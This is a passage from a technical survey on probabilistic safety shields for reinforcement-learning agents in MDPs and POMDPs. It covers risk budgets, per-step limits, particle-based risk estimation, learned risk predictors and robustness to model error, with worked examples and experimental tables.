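Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor with 15 states, a power-management problem with 797 states, and two drone-delivery grids with 1,859 and about 87,000 states. The table gives some of their results for a greedy agent that ignores safety. Each cell shows the total risk with the shield, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed over 50 steps.

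| Model and λ | Risk without a shield | Safest actions only | Fixed margin above the minimum | Built between episodes | Built from a log | Built without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% | 0.100, 20% | 0, 2% |
| Power, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.047, 84% | 0.050, 85% | 0.044, 84% |
| Small drone grid, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% | 0.054, 24% |
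| Large drone grid, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% | 0, 16% |

The fixed-margin shield tests each action separately. In the power-management problem it never intervened, and the agent's risk was almost ten times the limit. On the large drone grid it was both safe and more permissive than the constructed shields, but a designer couldn't have relied on that. The optimistic shield did no better than the fixed margin on these models, and the pessimistic one was too conservative to be much use.

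Most of the constructed shields' advantage comes from memory. A memoryless shield must allow the same actions in a state however much risk the agent has already taken, and it allowed far fewer choices on both drone grids. But when the agent chose at random on the small grid, the memoryless shield allowed 81 percent of choices at λ = 0.2, while the shields with memory stayed at 72 percent. Random agents rarely repeat a history, so shields with memory can seldom reuse a decision about a particular history.

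The shields added modest runtime overhead. The slowest answered about 700 queries per second, and none needed more than 500 MB of extra memory. But all of them start from the exact minimal risk in every state. Computing this took less than a second here, but it is generally infeasible for a POMDP.

### What changes when the state is hidden

The impossibility result carries over to POMDPs because an MDP is a POMDP whose observations reveal the state. The problem also occurs when states are hidden, as the fork shows. Suppose that after a first reading of "left", the agent goes right at once with probability 0.3 and otherwise follows the safest policy. Its total risk is 0.0470. An agent that takes the same gamble only after a first "right" has the same risk. With λ = 0.05, a strongly permissive shield has to allow both gambles, but an agent that takes both has a total risk of 0.0579, which is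 above the threshold.

Heck and colleagues assume a finite MDP that the designer knows completely, though they expect the method to extend to models of only the safety-relevant part. How much of this a shield for beliefs needs depends on the construction:

- The optimistic shield uses minimal risks only along the current history. With upper bounds in their place it would keep its weak safety guarantee but would no longer be strongly permissive.
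- The pessimistic shield needs the highest risk of any policy. The value for a fully informed agent is an upper bound on this and is easy to compute.
- The shields built from histories use minimal risks only where the stored histories end. An upper bound that belongs to a real fallback policy would be enough there, so the belief MDP could be infinite.
- The memoryless construction has to analyse the whole model for each addition, and it generalizes only if the same state comes up again. It therefore suits POMDPs with few reachable beliefs.

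### A risk budget for beliefs

A simpler rule gives strong safety for any POMDP if the designer has an inductive upper bound U on the minimal risk, such as the one from a fallback controller's alpha-vectors. Because U is inductive, every belief has a fallback action that doesn't raise U on average. U must be 1 after a failure, 0 after a safe ending and between 0 and 1 otherwise.

The shield charges each action for the amount by which it raises U on average:

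$$c(b,a) = \max\Big(0,\; r(b,a) + \sum_o P(o, \text{no failure} \mid b,a)\,U(b') - U(b)\Big)$$

The risk budget is λ − U(b₀), where b₀ is the starting belief, and it must not be negative. The shield allows an action if the action's charge plus all earlier charges in the run is at most the budget. Otherwise it imposes the fallback action, whose charge is zero.

To see that this keeps the total risk within λ, let Uₜ be the bound after t actions and cₜ the charge for the next action. Whatever the history, the definition of the charge gives

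$$\mathbb{E}[U_{t+1} \mid \text{history}] \le U_t + c_t$$

Now average over all histories and add up these inequalities for the first n actions. The intermediate values of U cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[U_n] \;\le\; U(b_0) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} c_t\Big] \;\le\; U(b_0) + \lambda - U(b_0) \;=\; \lambda$$

Runs that have failed contribute 1 to the average on the left, and all others contribute at least 0. The probability of failing within n actions is therefore at most λ. Since this holds for every n, the probability of ever failing is also at most λ.

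The proof holds for any agent, including one that acts at random, learns during the run or tries to cause a failure. It assumes that the model is correct and the beliefs are exact. If failures are silent, the same argument works with the average of U over all observations, provided that U(b) is at least the probability that the run has already failed.

At the fork with λ = 0.05 and the exact minimal risk as U, the budget is 0.05 − 0.0361 = 0.0139. If all readings agree, a robot that wants to keep scanning gets this far:

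| Scan | Lead before it | Charge | Total charged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0 | 0 | allow |
| 2nd | 1 | 0 | 0 | allow |
| 3rd | 2 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | allow |
| 4th | 3 | 0.0100 | 0.0119 | allow |
| 5th | 4 | 0.0100 | 0.0219 | block |

The first two scans are part of the safest policy and add no extra risk. The next two are needless, but the shield permits them. It blocks the third needless scan and sends the robot down the branch away from the suspected hazard. If the readings disagree more often, the shield may allow more scans, because a needless scan at a lead of two adds little risk. A robot that scans whenever this shield allows it has a total risk of 0.0478, whereas the test at each step would have let it scan until it failed.

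An unlucky reading doesn't reduce the budget. In the case with the tip and λ = 0.03, the budget is 0.0037. If the first reading contradicts the tip and takes the robot back to the even belief, the full budget is still available, and the robot can later use 0.0019 of it on a needless scan at a lead of two. The proof also gives a limit on how often a run becomes very dangerous. If we stop each run at the first belief where U is at least u, the average of U is still at most λ, so at most a fraction λ/u of runs reach such a belief. With λ = 0.05, at most one run in ten reaches a belief where U is at least 0.5, including the runs that fail.

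Unlike the optimistic shield, this rule doesn't weight the charges by the probability of the path. That keeps the total risk within λ, but the budget left unspent on one path can't be used on any other. For example, after a first "left", the gamble of going right at a lead of one has a charge of 0.1 − 0.0263 = 0.0737. The shield blocks it, although an agent that takes this gamble with probability 0.3 after "left" and never after "right" is safe overall. If the agent gives the shield its probabilities instead of a single action, the shield can charge the average. Going right with probability 0.3 then has a charge of 0.3 × 0.0737 = 0.0221, which is still too much, but going right with probability 0.1 has a charge of 0.0074, which the shield allows.

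A loose bound reduces the budget from the start. With the policy that scans until the lead is three, U(b₀) is 0.0381 and the budget is 0.0119. With the policy that follows the next reading, U(b₀) is 0.109, which already exceeds 0.05, so no guarantee at that threshold is possible. The shield can recover some of this loss during the run. If an action lowers U on average, its charge can be negative. If the shield finds a better fallback policy for the current belief, it can subtract the drop in U from the total charged. The sum still cancels in the same way, as long as the total never exceeds the budget.

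### Limits for each step

A designer might prefer to fix the limits for all steps in advance, as *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does for systems with visible states. It allows the agent's action at step t only if the risk of taking that action and then switching to a backup policy is below a limit εₜ, and the limits add up to at most λ. Each limit can be λ/T for a run of T steps, and for an endless run the limits can shrink in proportion to 1/(t + 1)².

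The theorem behind this rule needs a correction, because its proof leaves out the risk of the backup policy's own actions before the agent's last allowed action. Take λ = 0.05 and the shrinking limits, which start at 0.0304 and 0.0076. Suppose the first action is unavoidable and fails with probability 0.045. This exceeds the first limit, so the shield hands over to the backup policy, which has to take the same action. If the agent survives, it can choose between a safe action and one that fails with probability 0.007, which is within the second limit. If it chooses the riskier action, the total risk is 0.045 + 0.955 × 0.007 = 0.0517, which exceeds λ. The rule is sound if the limits add up to λ − U(b₀) instead of λ, since the limits then also bound the charges in the budget proof.

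Fixed limits also waste risk, because the agent can't carry over what it doesn't use at one step. Goodall and Belardinelli say equal limits are typically too conservative and discuss keeping a running balance instead. Subtracting the full risk of every action would count the same future failures repeatedly. At the fork, for example, the first scan would reduce a balance of 0.05 to 0.0139, which is too low to allow the second scan's risk of 0.0263. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore subtract only the immediate risk and adjust the balance to account for the agent having survived the step. One natural adjustment is to replace a balance ε with (ε − r)/(1 − r), where r is the immediate risk.

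With that formula, the balance at the fork goes from 0.05 to 0.0404, 0.0307, 0.0209, 0.0110 and 0.0010 over five scans. A robot that scans whenever the balance covers the action risk, and otherwise follows the safest policy, has a total risk of 0.0509, slightly over the limit. This happens because the balance doesn't depend on what the robot observes. After two contradictory readings, the balance is 0.0307, but even the safest policy has a risk of 0.0361. A sound rule has to keep the balance at least as large as the safest policy's risk after every observation.

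*Vulcan* (2018), a planner for systems with visible states, also turns a limit on total risk into a condition on each history. It computes the probability that the actions in the history would have caused a failure along the way, then rescales it so that its average over histories satisfies the condition needed for the proof.

### Letting the agent assign the risk

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lets the agent decide where to spend its risk. Each state carries a level q, the highest probability of failure still permitted from there, and the run starts with q = λ. Along with its action, the agent chooses a level for every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice under two conditions:

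- The average of the next levels, with 1 for bad states, is at most q.
- No next level is below an inductive upper bound on the minimal risk of that state.

The second condition guarantees that the agent can always continue within the rules. The safety proof resembles the one for the budget. The levels never rise on average, so by induction the probability of failing within n steps is at most q for every n.

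In the example with two rooms, an agent under this shield can assign a level of 1 to one room and 0 to the other, or 0.5 to each. It can't assign 1 to both, because the average would exceed 0.5. The impossibility result doesn't apply, since the agent has to declare in advance how much risk it may take in the room it doesn't enter. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which extends the method to uncertain transition probabilities, can therefore prove that its shield admits only safe policies and that, with an exact bound, it also achieves the reward of the best safe policy.

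The budget rule is a special case in which the shield assigns the levels itself, giving every next belief its own bound U(b′) plus whatever is left of the budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also pass on the allowance with the same slack for every next state. The agent then has less to choose, but they prove that this preserves the best safe reward only for deterministic environments. When several outcomes are possible, an agent may do better by saving its risk allowance for one of them.

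Choosing the levels makes learning harder. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that its agents stayed safe throughout training in every test environment, the largest with a safety model of more than 100,000 states. But they learned somewhat more slowly than unshielded agents, and much more slowly where the shortest route ran past lava. Goodall and Belardinelli compared this shield with their own, giving both the exact transition probabilities:

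| Environment | Required safety probability | Limits for each step: reward, safety | Agent-assigned levels: reward, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4, 0.951 | −26.0, 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.933, 0.978 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3, 0.997 | 19.0, 0.985 |
| Mini-Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995, 0.997 | 0.966, 0.993 |

The simpler shield earned more reward in all four environments. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the number of extra choices, which grows with the number of actions and next states. Two safety figures fall below the requirement, but the shortfall is within the measurement error.

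To use levels in a POMDP, the agent would choose one level q_o for each observation instead of each next state. The conditions become

$$r(b,a) + \sum_o P(o, \text{no failure} \mid b,a)\, q_o \le q, \qquad q_o \ge U(b')$$

If the agent scans at the start of the fork with λ = 0.05, the levels it assigns to the readings "left" and "right" can add up to at most 0.0808, and each must be at least 0.0263, so it can give "left" up to 0.0545. After a first "left", it may go right immediately with probability up to 0.38. The budget rule would have given both readings the same extra allowance, and so would have allowed a much lower probability of going right.

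The safety proof doesn't depend on the number of states, so it also holds for infinitely many beliefs. It requires exact belief updates and an inductive bound at every belief the agent can reach, and the agent needs both the belief and the current level as inputs. The reward guarantee is harder to extend to POMDPs because it relies on a bound close to the true minimal risk, and nobody can say in advance how long that bound takes to compute.

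*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* covers infinite systems if the designer can group their states into a finite safety model. A grid over beliefs usually isn't such a model, because two beliefs in the same cell can give the next observation different probabilities. The designer would need sets of probabilities wide enough to cover every belief in the cell, which would make the shield more cautious.

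Chatterjee and colleagues avoid the infinite belief space by planning on a finite tree of histories. At each decision, their planner simulates possible futures and uses a linear program to find the randomized policy that earns the most reward while keeping the risk over the explored tree within the limit. The program can allow more risk on one branch than another, as the agent does when it assigns levels. But the planner chooses the actions itself, whereas a shield must work with whatever the agent proposes.

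## Estimating risk from samples or with a learned predictor

The risk budget and the bounds it relies on require exact beliefs. But a drone's position, its speed and the wind are continuous, so a shield cannot store a probability for every combination of them. Instead, the shield can keep a few hundred sampled states and estimate an action's risk by simulation. The resulting bounds hold only with a stated probability, unlike those computed at selected beliefs.

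### Beliefs made of samples

A particle filter represents the belief by a set of sampled states, called particles, each with a weight. Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, describe the usual update:

1. Simulate the action once or more from each particle.
2. Multiply each weight by the probability of the actual observation in the particle's new state.
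3. When a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new set in proportion to the weights. This step, called resampling, copies the heavy particles and drops most of the light ones.

Resampling can delete a possibility that still matters. At the fork, when "left" readings outnumber "right" readings by three, the exact probability that the hazard is on the right is 0.00137. If the filter draws 500 particles from this belief, there is a 50 percent chance that none has the hazard on the right. Since the hazard never moves, no later reading can restore that possibility. Three "right" readings in a row would return the exact belief to 0.5, but a filter that had lost the possibility would still give "go right" a risk of zero.

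### Three sources of error

To test an action, the shield draws a state from its particles, simulates the action and then a fallback policy, and records whether the run fails. The share of failures in N such simulations, written p̂, is an estimate of the action's risk. (As at the leaves of a belief tree, an unfinished run counts as a failure unless the shield can prove that it is safe.)

The first possible error is in the belief, and more simulations don't correct it. If the filter has dropped the possibility that the hazard is on one side of the fork, even 10,000 simulations will never place it there. The second error comes from simulating only some of the possible futures, and it shrinks as N grows.

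The third error comes from the policy assumed for the future. As with exact beliefs, assuming a fallback policy that uses only observations makes the shield too cautious on average, whereas simulating an agent that can see the state underestimates the risk. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) divides a planner's error in a similar way and adds a term for errors in a model that the planner learns as it goes.

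Choosing the fallback policy by simulation can also make its risk look too low. Suppose ten policies each have a true risk of 0.05, and the shield simulates each of them 100 times. With probability 0.72, at least one policy fails no more than twice, so the policy that looks safest has an estimated risk of 0.02 or less. The shield should therefore choose a policy with one set of simulations and estimate its risk with a new set.

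A finite-state controller takes little compute as a fallback because it needs only the observations. A policy that acts on beliefs needs its own particle filter inside every simulation, so with 500 particles, each simulated step takes about 500 times as much compute.

### How many simulations a threshold needs

Suppose that N independent simulations produce no failures. If the true risk is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^N. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 0.05:

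$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

500 simulations without a failure support a risk of at most 0.6 percent. Likewise, if none of 500 independent particles is unsafe, up to 0.6 percent of the belief could still be unsafe. Resampled particles support only a weaker bound, because many are copies of each other.

If some simulations fail, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple interval. With probability at least 1 − η, the true risk lies within

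$$\hat p \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2N}}$$

A shield needs only the upper end of the confidence interval, so ln(1/η) can replace ln(2/η). With N = 500 samples and η = 0.05, the margin is 0.055, so the bound is too high to certify λ = 0.05 even if no sample fails. Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare failures because it doesn't account for the low variance in their number. An exact binomial test is much better for small thresholds.

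The table gives the number of simulations needed for 95 percent confidence. The last column assumes that the true risk is half the threshold and that the designer wants the action to pass the test nine times out of ten.

| Threshold λ | No failures, exact bound | No failures, Hoeffding | True risk λ/2, exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 600 | about 500 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 14,979 | about 2,600 |
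| 0.001 | 2,995 | about 1.5 million | about 26,000 |

The first column gives the minimum number of simulations, which is enough only if none of them fail, and an acceptable action often won't meet that condition. "Scan" at the even belief has a risk of 0.0361 with the best fallback, so it gets through 59 simulations without a failure only 11 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance of certifying it at λ = 0.05, the shield needs about 1,850 simulations. It has to fix this number in advance, because the stated confidence no longer holds if it keeps simulating until the result passes.

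### Testing many actions at many steps

A shield that tests four actions at each of 50 steps makes 200 tests. If each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous action, some wrong approvals are likely. To keep the chance of any wrong approval below 5 percent, the shield can give each test an error probability of 0.05/200 = 0.00025. At λ = 0.05, a test that approves an action only if no simulation fails then needs 162 simulations instead of 59. The correction remains practical because the number of simulations grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests.

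The error probability also adds to the risk of the run. If correct tests would keep the total risk within λ, and the chance of at least one wrong approval is η, the system fails with probability at most λ + η. With both at 0.05, the bound on failure is 0.10. A designer who wants a bound of 0.05 could use λ = 0.045 and η = 0.005.

Costs rise much faster if the shield also has to search for the best later actions. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, give a bound for a planner that samples N next beliefs for each action and repeats this for D levels. With costs between 0 and 1 and |A| actions, its error is at most

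$$\frac{D(D+1)}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2|A|}{\eta}\cdot\frac{(|A|N)^D-1}{|A|N-1}\right)}$$

with probability at least 1 − η. For four actions, five levels, N = 500 and η = 0.05, this comes to 2.8, which is useless for a probability. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 95 million samples per action at every belief in the tree. Testing one fixed fallback policy avoids this growth, because the shield then has a single probability to estimate.

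The planner in that paper limits a different kind of risk, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). At each step, it replaces the average cost over the belief with the average over the worst fraction α of the states. If the only cost is 1 for a failure, CVaR is the immediate failure probability divided by α, capped at 1. For "scan" with α = 0.05, it is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. CVaR therefore adds little when failure is all or nothing, but it can distinguish a light scrape from a serious crash.

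### Error bounds for particle beliefs

The risk of a fixed policy at a belief is the weighted average of its alpha-vector, so the error due to the particles is the error in one average. Lim and colleagues bound errors of this kind. For a function with values between 0 and 1 and C weighted particles, the estimated average is within x of the true one with probability at least

$$1 - 3\exp\!\left(-C\left(\frac{x}{d} - \frac{1}{\sqrt C}\right)^2\right)$$

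provided that x is greater than d/√C. Here d is a limit on how much more likely the observations so far can be under one particular sequence of states than on average. If we leave out failed scans, d is at most 2 at the fork, since the readings can at most double a probability that starts at 0.5. For an error of 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, the formula then requires about 366,000 particles.

A precise sensor makes d large. If a robot could be anywhere in a corridor 1,000 metres long and a reading narrows its position to one metre, d is about 1,000. Few particles will be in the right metre, and the number of particles required grows with the square of d.

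Lim and colleagues extend this result from one average to the value of the best policy. They assume that:

- the number of actions is finite and rewards are bounded;
- the ratio d has a finite limit for every sequence of observations;
- the planner can simulate the system and calculate observation probabilities;
- every run ends within a fixed number of steps;
- the beliefs are ones that can arise from the starting belief.

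The method's main attraction is that the required number of particles doesn't depend directly on the number of states. But for three actions, five steps, values between 0 and 1, d = 2 and an error of 0.01 per step, their formula gives about 51 million particles. They use the algorithm in the proof only as a theoretical tool, and found that a modest number of particles often works well in practice. Their guarantee for repeated planning assumes that an exact filter processes the real observations, so it doesn't cover a robot that tracks its real state with particles.

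Pariente and Indelman build on this analysis. In their version, the particles must reproduce the whole distribution of costs, not only the average, and the bound on the particle error grows by a factor of 1/α. A planner that uses only the worst 1 percent of states therefore needs much better particles than one that averages over all of them.

### ConstrainedZero and its learned predictor

ConstrainedZero, by Moss and colleagues, replaces most of the simulation with a neural network. The network takes a summary of the belief and returns an estimated value, a probability for each action and a probability of failure. To train the failure output, the method runs complete episodes and labels each belief by whether the episode failed from that point on. The output therefore estimates the failure probability of the planner used in training, not the minimal risk.

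The summary may also omit information that affects the risk. In two of the three test problems, it contains only means and standard deviations. Suppose one belief puts a robot at −1 or +1 with equal probability, and another puts it at 0 with probability 0.96 and at −5 or +5 with probability 0.02 each. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If there is a pit at +5, the first belief has no immediate risk and the second has a risk of 0.02, but the network gives both the same estimate because their summaries are identical.

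To choose an action, the planner searches a tree of simulated beliefs. Each time it visits an action, it combines the action's immediate failure probability with the risk estimate for the next belief, and it averages the results over all visits. It then selects the most promising action among those whose average is within the current threshold. Because the visits include exploratory choices, the average can be higher or lower than the risk of the policy the planner finally uses.

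The planner adapts a separate threshold at each belief. If an action's estimate exceeds the threshold, the threshold rises by a small step size times one minus the target. Otherwise it falls by the step size times the target. With a target of 0.01, each rise is 99 times as large as each fall. The planner then keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest estimates among the actions it has tried, so at least one action always passes. When selecting actions, it never uses a threshold below the target. At the fork with a target of 0.03 and exact estimates, the threshold at the even belief would rise to at least 0.0361, and the planner would scan.

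Moss and colleagues tested the method on three problems, with 100 episodes each. In LightDark, an agent on a line must stop near the origin but gets accurate position readings only near a light some distance away. The other two problems are avoiding aircraft collisions and storing carbon dioxide underground without leaks. The last column is calculated from the number of failures in the 100 episodes.

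| Problem | Target | Failure rate | Without adaptation | Without the network | 95 percent upper bound for the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.047 |
| Collision avoidance | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.030 |
| Carbon storage | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.102 |

The method is clearly better than its two reduced versions, but 100 episodes are too few to confirm that it meets any of the targets. Adaptation prevents failures, which is surprising because it can only loosen the threshold at a given belief. A likely explanation is that without adaptation, no action passes the threshold at some beliefs. The selection formula then gives every action a score of zero, and the planner ignores risk.

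The adaptation rule comes from a statistical method with a convergence guarantee, but that guarantee doesn't limit the failure probability. The rule counts an "error" when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, so it counts none if the network wrongly predicts no risk. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the threshold with approximate estimates may cause deviations from the target. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that nobody knows how inaccurate the network is, particularly when the real system differs from the simulations used in training. A shield could still use the network to suggest a fallback policy, provided it tests the policy with independent simulations.

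### Constraints on each sampled belief

Chance-constrained planners limit the probability of failure averaged over future observations. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, instead test each future belief. A belief passes if it gives safe states a probability of at least δ, and a sequence of beliefs passes if all its beliefs do. An action is acceptable if the sequence of future beliefs that follows it passes with probability at least 1 − ε. When ε = 0, this resembles Wang's requirement because it limits the risk in each belief, not just the average risk.

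The planner estimates the share of passing sequences from m samples, and it can often stop early because the remaining samples can't change the verdict. With m = 100 and ε = 0.1, it can accept an action once 90 sequences have passed or reject it once 11 have failed.

If ε = 0, a single failing belief is enough to prune the action that led to it. The 2023 paper proves that this pruning is exact for the sampled tree, meaning that an action remains if and only if it satisfies the sampled constraint. By contrast, the pruning rule in *RAO* can leave unacceptable actions in the tree, so the planner has to check them again later.

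Pruning a sampled tree exactly doesn't give certainty about futures the sample missed. Suppose the tree has ten observations after the first action and ten more after each of these. The resulting 100 sequences are not independent samples, because they share only ten first observations. If all of them pass, treating the ten groups as the independent samples gives a 95 percent upper bound of 26 percent on the share of failing sequences, compared with 3 percent for 100 independent sequences. Even the 26 percent bound is valid only if the planner didn't use the same samples to choose the later actions.

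The experiments compared this planner with a chance-constrained one in two tasks, reaching a goal and following a moving target. In each trial, the robot planned and moved 21 times around an obstacle. With a look-ahead of one action, the numbers of trials with a collision, out of 50, were:

| δ | Goal: constraint on each belief | Goal: chance constraint | Target: constraint on each belief | Target: chance constraint |
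|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 19 | 3 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 37 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 39 | 5 | 43 |

A chance constraint that permits a 10 percent risk at each of 21 steps permits a total risk of 89 percent, so the same δ is much less strict when it applies to an average. The comparison therefore doesn't show that averaging is wrong. With a look-ahead of two actions, the difference mostly disappeared. In the goal task with δ = 0.9, the planner that constrained each belief had five collisions, and the faster of two chance-constrained planners had seven.

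The gain in speed from constraining each belief is more convincing. A chance-constrained planner carries forward only the safe part of each belief when it calculates risk, but the whole belief when it calculates reward. These two calculations give different probabilities for the next observation, so the planner must reweight its samples. In the two-action goal task, planning took 1,899 seconds with reweighting, 445 seconds with an approximation that skips reweighting, and 360 seconds with the constraint on each belief.

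Zhitnikov and Indelman's later planner can stop at any time. When it finds an unsafe belief, it deletes the action that led there and removes that action's contribution from the values higher in the tree, so the remaining tree contains only actions that have passed every check so far. This is a problem for a shield because an action that the planner has barely examined is the most likely to pass. The planner reduces the problem by also checking the belief after the action but before the observation. This belief averages over all possible observations, including those the planner hasn't sampled.

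Longer searches can cause the opposite problem. If the robot's motion model allows errors of any size, as a normal distribution does, a long enough search will find an unsafe belief after every action. Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore cut off the largest motion errors. They also treat the particle filter as deterministic and leave its randomness to future work, so their guarantee does not cover error in the belief. A shield based on this planner would need to add a margin for that error and draw a minimum number of independent samples for each action before allowing it.

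## Errors in the model and what tests have found

A guarantee computed from a model holds only if the model is right. Running more simulations reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct the error caused by a wrong value for sensor accuracy.

### How a wrong probability breaks a threshold

Suppose the scanner at the fork is right 80 percent of the time, but the shield still uses 90 percent. At a lead of two, the shield calculates a 0.012 chance of error and allows the branch away from the suspected hazard at λ = 0.05, although the true chance is 0.059.

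The error is larger over the whole run because a poor scanner also produces misleading leads more often. The policy that scans to a lead of two fails with probability 0.0861, while the shield computes 0.0361. A shield with the correct accuracy would not allow the run to start, since no policy for this scanner has a risk below 0.0619.

| True accuracy | Scan to a lead of two | Scan to a lead of three |
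|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0361 | 0.0381 |
| 0.85 | 0.0559 | 0.0468 |
| 0.80 | 0.0861 | 0.0619 |

At λ = 0.05, the policy that stops at a lead of two tolerates accuracy as low as about 0.863, and the one that stops at three tolerates accuracy as low as about 0.837. Stopping at three looks slightly worse in the model, but it is the better fallback if the accuracy is in doubt.

In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) compute this kind of tolerance for any finite-state controller. They look for the largest deviation δ in the observation probabilities at which the controller's worst-case value still meets a threshold. The worst-case value never improves as δ grows, so they can find this limit by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

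The deviation may stay fixed for the whole run or change with the history. For changing deviations, Kraske and colleagues prove that it is enough to consider errors that depend on the controller's current node. The computation then takes polynomial time, whereas with fixed deviations it can take exponential time. At the fork, both kinds of deviation give δ = 0.037 for the policy that stops at a lead of two, because a wrong reading is the worse outcome at every node. The method can handle POMDPs with tens of thousands of states, but it requires a discount factor for endless runs. A designer who wants the undiscounted risk would have to limit the length of the run.

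If each scan fails with probability 0.016 instead of 0.01, the same policy's total risk exceeds 0.05. An error in the starting probability, assumed to be 0.5, does not change the policy's total risk, because that risk is the same whichever side the hazard is on.

If the model's probability for any set of next states and readings is off by at most η at every step, then under any policy the probability of failing within n steps is off by at most nη. This is because the model and the true system can share their random draws so that they first differ at any given step with probability at most η. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 over 20 steps by this bound, η has to be at most 0.0005. Few designers know their probabilities that precisely, so it is usually better to compute how an error affects the particular policy.

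Support-based shields, which use only the set of possible states, don't have this problem. Carr and colleagues prove that such a shield stays valid for every POMDP with the same possible transitions, whatever their probabilities. If the system only has to avoid bad states, the shield also stays valid when the model contains transitions that never happen. If the system also has to reach a goal, these extra transitions can do harm, because the model's only route to the goal may not exist in the real system.

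The guarantee breaks if the model omits a possible transition or observation. Suppose a scan is harmless and correct 99.9 percent of the time, but the designer models it as always correct. The shield then lets the robot choose a branch after one scan, and one run in a thousand ends in the hazard.

The belief update also fails if the robot reads "left" and then "right", because the model gives this sequence probability zero and the formula divides by zero. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that shields computed from a game against the environment have a similar gap, because the shields' behaviour is undefined in situations that the model rules out. A designer should decide in advance what the shield does in such situations, for example stop the system, and should count how often they occur.

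### Probability intervals from labelled data

Sensor accuracies are usually estimated from data. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, William Scarbro and Ravi Mangal consider systems whose transition probabilities are known but whose perception is a neural network with unknown error rates. They use labelled examples, which record both the true state and the network's output, to count how often each output occurred in each state. From these counts they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each output's probability in each state. For any sample size, the interval contains the true probability with at least the stated confidence.

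Suppose the designer of the fork tests the scanner 100 times with the hazard on each side, and it is right 90 times on each. The 95 percent interval for its accuracy is then 0.824 to 0.951 on each side. Each interval is wrong with probability at most 0.05, so both are correct with probability at least 0.90. If the accuracy is 0.824 on both sides, scanning to a lead of two has a risk of 0.070 and scanning to a lead of three has a risk of 0.054. Both risks exceed λ = 0.05, so the shield can't certify either policy.

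With 400 tests per side and the same share of errors, the lowest accuracy rises to 0.866. The two risks are then 0.048 and 0.043, and both policies pass. If the interval were computed with Hoeffding's inequality instead, the lowest accuracy for the same 400 tests would be 0.832, and both policies would fail again, with risks of 0.065 and 0.051.

Because Scarbro and Mangal estimate the error rates separately for each state, the intervals stay valid even if the agent visits some states more often than it did in the data. If the error rates change, for example because of fog on the camera, the intervals stay valid only if the new rates still lie inside them.

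### The worst-case test and its guarantee

When the sensor's probabilities are given as intervals, a history determines a set of beliefs, one for each combination of probabilities that the intervals allow. At the fork, a single belief returns to exactly 0.5 after the readings "left" and then "right". With accuracies between 0.824 and 0.951, the belief in "hazard left" after the same readings could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.76. If the accuracies may also change between scans, the range is 0.19 to 0.81.

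Scarbro and Mangal allow such changes. The exact set of possible beliefs becomes too complex to store after a few steps, so their shield keeps a simpler set that contains it, which they call an envelope. In their implementation, the envelope consists of a lowest and a highest probability for each state, and linear programs update these limits after every observation. The shield allows an action if, for every belief in the envelope, a shield designed for known states would allow it with probability at least β. The extra beliefs in the envelope can only make this test stricter.

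On one test system, the envelope's worst-case score averaged 0.048 below the lowest score found by sampling beliefs under the same assumptions. Sampling can miss the worst beliefs, so the envelope's real error is probably smaller. But with β = 0.95, even an error of 0.024, half the measured difference, could block an action whose true worst-case score is 0.97.

The test still doesn't compute minimal risk, so "scan" gets a perfect score at the fork no matter how inaccurate the scanner is. The envelope protects against misjudging the current state, but not against the greater danger that a poor sensor creates later.

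The guarantee covers a fixed number of steps. Let C be a certified set of safe states, and suppose that the shield for known states allows an action only if the next state lies in C with probability at least γ. If the run starts in C, the agent takes only allowed actions and the intervals are correct, then

$$P(\text{the system stays in } C \text{ for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H$$

Each step multiplies the bound by βγ. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, the bound falls to 0.36 after 20 steps and 0.28 after 25. For it to be 0.95 after 20 steps, βγ would have to be about 0.9974. The guarantee also assumes that some action always passes, so it doesn't cover runs that reach a point where none does.

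### Tests on four systems

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on four systems:

- In TaxiNet, an aircraft follows the centre line of a runway with a camera. The model has 16 states and 16 observations, and a run lasts 20 steps. The perception errors come from real taxiing data.
- In Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid with obstacles. There are 50 states but only 3 observations, and a run lasts 25 steps.
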